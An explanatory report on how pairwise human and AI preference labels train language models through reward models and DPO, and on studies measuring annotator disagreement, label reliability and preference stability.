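# Human preference labels as a noisy signal: learning from pairwise choices when several answers are reasonable

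## How pairwise labels train a model, and when a label is arbitrary

Companies train AI chatbots partly on comparisons between responses. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a prompt and two responses and chooses which one they think is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Training on many thousands of these labels makes a language model more likely to write the kind of response that annotators chose.

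Pairwise comparison is useful when a prompt has no single correct answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the correct answer, but a reader can say which is better, and can do so more easily than write a good poem. When both responses are defensible, however, the label may depend on who chose, on facts missing from the prompt, or on nothing stable. Researchers have studied how common such labels are, what a model learns from them, and whether changing the data or the training helps.

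### Collecting a label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I have $20,000 to invest for the long term. Should I put it in all at once or in monthly instalments?" Response A recommends investing it all now, because markets have tended to rise over long periods and money held in cash usually misses some of the gain. Response B recommends twelve equal instalments, because a crash just after one large purchase would be painful and might lead the investor to sell when prices are lowest. Both responses are accurate and clearly written. The annotator has to pick one without knowing anything about the asker beyond the prompt.

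This is a close pair, meaning that a population of annotators would split almost evenly between the two responses. The interface determines how much of an annotator's hesitation is recorded. Some interfaces offer a tie. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint. Even when annotators give graded answers, however, developers usually reduce them to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response before training, as Lambert explains. An annotator who barely leaned towards A and one who was certain of A then produce identical records.

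### From labels to a trained model

The standard way to use these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. It first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example exchanges so that the model would answer questions rather than just continue the text. It then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a numerical score for each response. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, generated responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

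The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, and this difference is the reward gap. A gap of zero corresponds to a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a gap of 1.1 to about 75%, and a gap of 2.9 to about 95%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all labels:

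loss = −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Each label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one. The less likely the reward model had rated that choice, the stronger the push. If many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them choose A, the opposing pushes balance when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is zero for an even split and about 0.2 for a split of 55 to 45. A reward model can therefore represent the $20,000 pair correctly by giving both responses the same score. But if the pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, and the label is the same whether the choice was a toss-up or one that every annotator would have made. Only labels on similar pairs can then keep the gap near zero.

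In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that a single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the design of the interface. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

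Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry loss yields a formula that developers can minimise directly on the labels. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The basic version gives every pair the same weight in the loss, whether the label is on the $20,000 question or on a pair in which one response is nonsense.

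### The place of human labels in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training inputs. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the policy earns a reward if the check succeeds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these rewards as cheaper and less subjective than grading with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a response. No program can check the advice about the $20,000, though. In fields like that, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision.

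AI models also produce many of the labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model compares two responses using a principle from a written list. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of AI labels. The leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but they have not published the mix of human and AI labels used for their latest models. Using an AI model as the annotator does not make a close pair easier to separate. Like a human annotator, the model has to choose between responses A and B without knowing the asker's circumstances, and a written principle such as "choose the more helpful response" does not settle the choice.

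### Four reasons why labels conflict

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that applies survey research to RLHF, identifies three assumptions behind the usual procedure: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. If 100 annotators label the $20,000 pair and split 52 to 48, at least four explanations fit the result, and the developer should respond differently depending on which applies.

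Some annotators may have misread the question, clicked the wrong button, or missed an error in one of the responses. If response B had recommended twelve instalments of $1,500, it would have left $2,000 uninvested, and a hurried annotator might not have noticed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for this kind of disagreement, which hides a true label that better instructions or corrections could recover. If mistakes were the main cause, developers could ask more annotators and take the majority, remove careless annotators, or use a loss that allows for a certain share of reversed labels. Mistakes explain disagreement well when one response is clearly better, but they don't fit the original $20,000 pair well because both responses are sound, which leaves annotators little to get wrong.

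The split may instead reflect a real difference between people. An annotator who cares most about the expected return would always choose A, while one who dreads a sudden loss would always choose B, and neither label is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of 100 randomly sampled disagreements from each of two datasets, found personal taste and preferred length among the causes. The problem in this case comes from pooling the labels. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if a single annotator chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, the best-fitting scores recover that annotator's own distribution of preferences. They then simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, and pooled the labels without recording who gave which. The trained model chose lukewarm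 coffee, which neither annotator wanted.

The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues pooled labels from one simulated annotator who favoured short sentences and one who favoured long ones, and the model trained on them wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own distribution would produce. Because the annotators were artificial and had strong, opposite tastes, the experiments show that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. If real differences between annotators were the main cause of conflicting labels, developers would want to record who gave each label, then fit separate scores for different groups or let users choose. Recovering the groups afterwards is hard. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had given each label, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

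A third possibility is that annotators lack context that affects which response is better. An asker with a secure job and an emergency fund who sat calmly through the last crash has good reason to follow response A, while one who sold everything in that crash may be better off with B. Annotators who don't know these facts have to imagine an asker, and they imagine different ones, so even two annotators with identical values can disagree. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes this problem in the labelling of abusive comments online, and cites earlier work in which people changed their judgments of most comments after seeing the background. Hiring more annotators would only measure more precisely what annotators tend to imagine. It would be more useful to add the facts to the prompt, which could turn one close pair into two clear ones, or to train the model to ask for them.

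Finally, the annotator may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a "non-attitude", a person with no opinion answers because the task requires it. In a "constructed preference", the person forms a view on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. An annotator who has never thought about investing might choose B because its mention of a crash is vivid, then choose A the next day. The researchers recommend excluding non-attitude labels or giving them less weight, since a reward model personalised to such an annotator would be fitted to arbitrary answers. Constructed preferences are less clear-cut. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference, and the researchers accept that training on it can be defensible.

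In the last three cases, the label is arbitrary for training purposes because nothing in the prompt or the responses settles it, so another annotator, or the same one on another day, could reverse it. A misclick on a pair with an obvious winner is wrong, and a second look would correct it. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair looks the same under all four explanations, so a developer needs further evidence to tell them apart. Asking the same person again would expose many careless errors and unsettled preferences, and supplying the missing facts would show how much they mattered. But even a consistent annotator can mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would make the same choices if asked again, and they would disagree because they understood the question differently.

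### Random error and tilt

The cause of a conflict between labels often matters less for the trained model than whether the labels lean in a consistent direction. If 95% of careful annotators would choose response A, and 10% of all labels are reversed at random, the share for A drops to 86%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from about 2.9 to about 1.8, but A is still well ahead. Random reversals change nothing on an evenly split pair, because half of the labels still favour each response. Random error makes the scores less sharp, so developers need more labels, but the error averages out with enough of them.

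A tilt is a consistent preference, in the labels of close pairs, for some feature such as length or agreement with the user. Annotators who see no real difference between two responses still have to choose, and a minor feature may decide their choice. If the asker had added "I'm leaning towards instalments", response B might gain a few votes for agreeing. Lambert lists several tilts in preference data, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, and flattery.

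Collecting more labels does not remove a bias towards longer responses. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 close pairs in which one response is longer than the other. Without a bias, they would choose the longer response about 500 times, and chance would rarely move the count outside the range from 470 to 530. If they favoured the longer response 55% of the time, the expected count would be 550, which is only just distinguishable from chance. With 100,000 pairs, chance would rarely move the count more than about 300 from 50,000, while the same bias would raise it to around 55,000. The bias would then be unmistakable, and a reward model fitted to the larger dataset would learn to score longer responses higher.

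Any of the four causes can produce a tilt. Mistakes produce one if tired annotators overlook errors more often in long responses than in short ones, and missing context produces one if most annotators imagine the same sort of person asking. But an annotator who habitually picks the left-hand response does little lasting harm if the software shuffles the order, because the habit then favours each kind of response equally often.

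Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the opposite. This means AI annotators make fewer random errors but have more consistent leanings. Human labels are only relatively unbiased, since they tend to favour length and flattery, as already mentioned. A developer who switches to AI labels because they agree with one another more often may therefore be reducing random error, which more data would also have reduced, while adding bias that more data will reinforce.

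## How often annotators disagree, and about what

Public preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, either because only one person judged the pair or because the developers merged several judgments into one. Such data can't show how often annotators disagree. To measure that, researchers give the same pair to several people, keep every answer, and count how often the answers match.

### Agreement rates and chance

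Some of the first figures come from OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), pairs of paid annotators chose the same summary 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other at the same rate when they compared summaries from one of their models, so workers misunderstanding the task could not fully explain the disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar figure, 72.6%, for the InstructGPT annotators, whom OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not screen them for agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

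Annotators also agree less when a question asks them to weigh several qualities at once. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about which was safer, but only 61.7% of the time when they had to give one overall preference. Two people can agree that response A is more helpful and response B is safer, and still disagree about which quality matters more. Even on the narrower questions, annotators disagreed about a third of the time.

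Percentages like these are hard to compare across studies, because some agreement happens by luck. In OpenAI's earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their annotators agreed only 38% of the time on summaries, which looks far worse than 73%. But those annotators were picking the best of several summaries. With four options, two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time, and with two options they agree 50% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* defines as

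κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. There are several ways to define chance. The simplest in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, has each person toss a fair coin, which gives p_e = 0.5 for two options. On that definition, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to only 0.26. Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", although, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* concedes while using these labels, the boundaries are arbitrary.

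Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show that the same annotators can appear to mostly agree or to often disagree, depending on the measure. They had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, two students to a pair, with "no preference" as a third option. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either response, the figure rises to 81%, and the students picked opposite responses on the other 19%. Kappa for the same labels was 0.40.

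Even a chance-corrected figure is an average over pairs, and very different datasets can produce the same average. If a share p of annotators prefers response A, two annotators who choose independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement would be 73% if every pair split annotators 84 to 16, in which case no pair would be close. It would also be 73% if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, because 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Researchers need several labels on each pair to find out which description is closer to the truth.

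### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* examines annotator disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators, who could call either response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Earlier releases of both datasets merged the annotators' answers, and the main HelpSteer2 release also left out samples with high disagreement. For the paper, a team from New York University, the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and other institutions obtained and published the individual answers.

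The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between the two scores counted as a slight preference, and a difference of two or more points as a significant one. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. The team also calculated a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to disagreements between answers that are further apart on the scale. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both usually interpreted as only "fair" agreement. The two datasets differ in their prompts, their annotators and the form of the question, so the gap between 39% and 24% has no single explanation.

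These percentages can overstate or understate how many pairs are close. They can be too high because a single dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge. If 95% of people would choose response A, there is still an almost one in five chance that at least one of four annotators will choose B. They can be too low because the team's definition requires a more than slight preference. If four annotators split two against two on the answers about investing $20,000, and each called their preference slight, the pair would probably be close, but the definition would leave it out. A stricter category, in which annotators on both sides had a significant preference, made up 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that the team set aside for testing and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2, or roughly one pair in eight to one in seven.

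The team examined diverging pairs by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What separated the responses | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each response follows a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
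| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and the knowledge expected of the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request is acceptable to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do what the user asks | 4% | 4% |
| Answer or refusal | One response answers and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
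| Two refusals | The way in which each response declines | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed about six considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Annotators also disagreed when the task was underspecified. A HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. In a pair about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response listed some and the other rejected the idea.

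The team estimated that factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. This is evidence against treating disagreement mainly as mistakes to correct. It also helps explain how labels can favour longer answers overall even when annotators often disagree about length. If 55% of people prefer the longer response, two people picked at random will still disagree almost half the time.

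There are two reasons to be careful with the categories. First, when three members of the team independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Second, a difference visible in the responses may not be the annotator's reason for choosing one. For example, a split over a long answer and a short one would go into the same category whether the two annotators had firm, opposite preferences about length or had no real preference and chose by the most obvious difference.

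### How reward models score contested pairs

The team then tested whether reward models detect contested pairs. It trained two sets of Bradley-Terry reward models from Meta's small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One set learned from the majority label for each pair. The other learned from every annotator's label, so a three-to-one split appeared in the training data as three labels for one response and one for the other. The team then ran both sets on pairs held out of training. The figures below are the average probability that a reward model gave to whichever response it scored higher, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

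| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

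With majority labels, the MultiPref reward model was slightly more decisive on diverging pairs than on pairs where annotators agreed. In HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less decisive on diverging pairs. This is partly to be expected, because majority labels don't distinguish a three-to-one split from a unanimous choice.

Keeping every label made the reward models less confident about all pairs, not just those that divided annotators. In MultiPref, the average probability fell by about 0.12 on agreed pairs and by about 0.14 on diverging ones, which left the two averages almost equal. Conflicting labels for a pair do make the Bradley-Terry loss balance at a smaller reward gap, but for a new pair the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, which is probably where the difficulty lies. The models did this to some extent for ties, where the two responses may simply be similar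 in quality. They had not learned to predict disagreement over responses that differ greatly, as a long answer and a short one can.

An average of 0.663 may be justified for diverging pairs, since many of them have a real majority. The clearer failure is that small reward gaps did not identify contested pairs. The team tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair is ranked as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and Nemotron, a much larger reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Discarding pairs with small reward gaps would therefore not selectively remove the contested ones. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better than chance.

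AI annotators had a similar problem, often naming a winner even when people disagreed. Given a widely used judging prompt, a language model named a winner on 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Where people were divided over whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that, on topics without a consensus, language models could give balanced assessments in open-ended answers but tended to take a side when they acted as judges.

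It can also be unclear what a label means after several annotators' answers are merged. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that work on diverse preferences has shown that disagreement matters, but has not settled what a single winner measures when several responses are acceptable. When only one response is good and the label is error-free, the winner is the better answer, but for the necklace question the winner is just the length that was more popular among the four people who happened to see it.

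### When written principles do not settle the choice

Developers sometimes try to reduce this uncertainty by writing down what makes a response better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined how often a list of principles would identify the better response. They used 21 principles from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which had gathered suggestions from the public. They applied these to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. For each principle and each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, clearly followed the principle better.

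Each pair then fell into one of three groups. In a conflict, at least one principle favoured one response and at least one favoured the other. For example, if a user describes a symptom, a principle about being helpful may favour "take an aspirin", while one about referring people to experts may favour "see a doctor". In a consensus, at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. In a case of indifference, no principle favoured either. Conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs.

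When principles conflicted, the annotators behind Anthropic's data most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often favored being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle took priority every time, but their choices followed a rough ranking that nobody had written down.

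More surprisingly, the human labels often went against the principles even when there was a consensus among them, in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these labels "arbitrary", which is almost the opposite of how this report uses the word. Here it means that nothing settles the choice, whereas a consensus does settle it, and a label against the consensus may simply be wrong. Labels that are arbitrary in this report's sense are more likely where the principles are indifferent, or where they conflict and have no order of priority.

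The 28.9% is also probably too high as an estimate of human error. A consensus could consist of one principle that favoured an answer and twenty that did not apply, and the annotators had never seen the list of principles. GPT-4o's judgments defined the consensus, and other capable models did not always agree with them. When asked for an overall preference on Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o did so in less than 1%, as expected, because it was being compared with its own judgments. The gap between the human rate and the other models' rates suggests that the annotators did depart from the principles fairly often, but the audit cannot separate carelessness from reasonable judgments that the list failed to capture.

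### Experts and crowdworkers

Another common response to disagreement is to hire better-qualified annotators and treat their answers as correct. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) took this approach and found that ordinary human annotators were about 70% consistent with subject experts, while a group of AI annotators was about 64% consistent. Such comparisons measure accuracy only if the experts agree among themselves.

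Annotators often disagreed in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening labeled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, where a tie was one of the possible answers. To compare the groups without settling disagreements within either group, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On these pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These are presumably the easier pairs, so 9.2% is more likely to be too low than too high for the whole dataset.

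Despite this, both groups of annotators ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's designers and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items, but they also ranked its six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its average result over many pairs, and reversals in its favour on some pairs largely cancel reversals against it on others.

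Jha also showed that the identical rankings are weak evidence that rankings are stable. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most of the six models were far enough apart to keep their places, but two were separated by only 0.8 points and had a 38% chance of swapping. If the same shifts affected ten models spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain.

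The same reasoning applies to training, although Jha did not test it. Random reversals should largely cancel out in a reward model too, but a consistent difference between the groups would bias it. There is some evidence of such a difference in AI annotators. Three open-weight models that labelled a sample of MultiPref pairs agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown, but companies may have trained these models on labels from crowdworkers.

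### How many annotators a reliable label needs

If one person's label is unreliable, developers can combine labels from several people. OpenAI's summarisation team found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly studied the effect of adding annotators more systematically in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026). They took 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had about nine people rate the two responses to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. One group read the responses and another listened to a synthetic voice reading them aloud.

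The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between annotators and from unexplained variation. For text, the value for a single annotator was 0.241, so about three quarters of the variation had nothing to do with which response people were rating. Averaging helps because the unrelated variation shrinks as the number of annotators grows. If one annotator has reliability ρ, the average of k annotators has reliability

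kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.241, this gives 0.49 for three annotators, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine. By a common convention, 0.5 is "moderate" reliability and 0.75 is "good". Most preference datasets have one annotator for each response, whereas a developer would need three or four for moderately reliable ratings and nine or ten for good ones.

This figure covers a whole set of responses, but agreement differed greatly between easy and difficult pairs. Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate the responses. On the prompts where the AI ratings of the two responses were furthest apart, a single person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time. Where the AI ratings were closest, it did so only 49–52% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. The researchers suggest using the AI ratings to decide where extra human annotators are needed.

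When people are closely split between two responses, adding annotators does not remove the disagreement. If 55% of the population prefers response A, the majority among nine annotators will favour A only about 62% of the time. A much larger panel would identify the majority reliably, but it would also show that 45% of people prefer B. The estimated split is the panel's most useful result in this case, and a developer who keeps only the winner loses it.

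A panel's answer can also change with how the responses are presented. The people who read the responses and the people who listened to them preferred the same one on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar with text alone. Their students labelled the same 720 pairs twice, once by choosing between the responses and once by rating each separately. Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, but the pairs that caused strong disagreement overlapped by only 25%. This makes it hard to treat closeness as a fixed property of two texts. A developer who finds the contested pairs with one kind of question cannot assume that they will be the same under another.

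### Signs of indecision

Nearly all of this evidence consists of final choices, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people reached their choices. Its 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three participants per pair. They had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, so the software could record what they read, for how long, and in what order. Agreement was again low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level). The new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

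In about 18% of cases, a participant went back and forth between the two responses before choosing. People who disagreed about a pair did this more often than people who agreed, and they also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. However, people who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Participants most often re-read the response they were about to choose.

Participants often decided before reading to the end, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected. But people who disagreed had read about as much of the text as people who agreed (57% and 58% of the words), so skimming does not seem to explain the disagreement. The slower reading and the back-and-forth fit better with indecision, because someone who firmly prefers short answers would have little reason to go back and compare. However, the average differences are small, and a person with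 settled values may also hesitate when a response does well on one of them and badly on another.

Hesitation is only indirect evidence of whether a preference is stable, and when each person has judged the pair only once, developers cannot tell from the labels either. On the $20,000 question, for example, half of one population might always choose to invest at once and the other half always choose instalments, while everyone in a second population is undecided and in effect tosses a coin. If a developer picks annotators at random from either population and asks each of them once, every label has a 50% chance of favouring either response. Adding more annotators therefore does not help the developer tell the two populations apart.

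Records of who gave each label can help a little. An annotator who repeatedly picks the shorter response probably has a real taste for short answers, even if they never see the same pair twice. But these records reveal only tastes that apply to many pairs, and some datasets don't keep them. Jha had to set aside HelpSteer2 because it doesn't identify its annotators. The direct test is to show the same person the same pair again, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent answers as a sign that a label may not record a preference at all.

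## Whether the same person gives the same label twice

Suppose a developer shows the $20,000 pair to the same annotators a week later, with the responses in reverse order and the earlier answers hidden. Self-agreement, the share of annotators who choose the same response again, would be 100% among those with settled views and about 50% among those who choose at random.

Most real groups would fall between these extremes, which makes their results harder to interpret. A self-agreement rate of 68% could mean that 36% of the choices come from firm preferences and the other 64% are coin tosses, half of which match by luck (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). It could also mean that every annotator leans towards one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Most of the labels carry no information in the first case, but every label carries some in the second. Asking a third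 time would not distinguish the two cases, because in both, annotators would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. With four rounds, the share of pairs that get the same answer every time would differ slightly, at 44% in the first case and 41% in the second.

Self-agreement on a retest can also be misleading. It falls when annotators are careless or change their minds, and rises when they remember their earlier answers. Repeating the question reveals labels that vary at random, but not a consistent bias. For example, an annotator who has no preference but always breaks ties by choosing the longer response will give the same label every time.

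### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea of a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it, comes from political surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed three rounds of interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two rounds, compared with the 10 expected if everyone answered at random. Gradual changes of mind could not explain this, because first-round answers predicted third-round answers as well as second-round answers did. Answers to one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, fitted a population in which fewer than 20% had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random.

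Such surveys don't reliably indicate how many preference labels are non-attitudes. An annotator has two concrete responses to compare, while a survey respondent who has never thought about housing policy has little to base an answer on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many of these comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

When people construct a preference on the spot, it can depend on how the question is asked. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips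 on average, and participants chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus more on the sums of money when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. Sceptical economists repeated the experiments with higher stakes and other controls, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which is a normal part of annotation.

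Repeating the same question can fail to reveal that a preference is constructed. The gamblers might have made the same choice every day for a week and still set prices that contradicted it. Slovic also had people adjust pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, and in a later session asked them to choose one. They tended to choose the option that was better on the attribute they thought more important. Labels on a close pair can therefore be repeatable and consistently favor one side, even when the annotator considers the two responses equally good overall.

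### Retests of comparisons

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal facts and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

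| First choice | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We would expect this pattern if slight preferences were often close to coin tosses. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. But the sample is very small. Seventeen out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 75%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. With only ten people, one or two erratic participants could also have a large effect. Answering "about the same" on the second occasion counted as disagreement, so the remaining 32% includes people who moved to a tie as well as people who reversed their choice.

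Even so, 68% is lower than the study's design would suggest. An AI evaluator had selected pairs with large differences between the answers, which should have made choosing easier. The participants had also asked the questions themselves, so they knew their own circumstances, as the investor would in the $20,000 example. Missing context about the asker therefore can't easily explain why roughly a quarter of the strong preferences weren't repeated.

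A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with themselves. If a person picks one of two responses 85% of the time, two of their labels match about 75% of the time, but a model that always predicts that response is right 85% of the time. So the 73.9% self-agreement rate is not an upper limit for the researchers' reward model, whose 72.8% accuracy they describe as approaching that rate.

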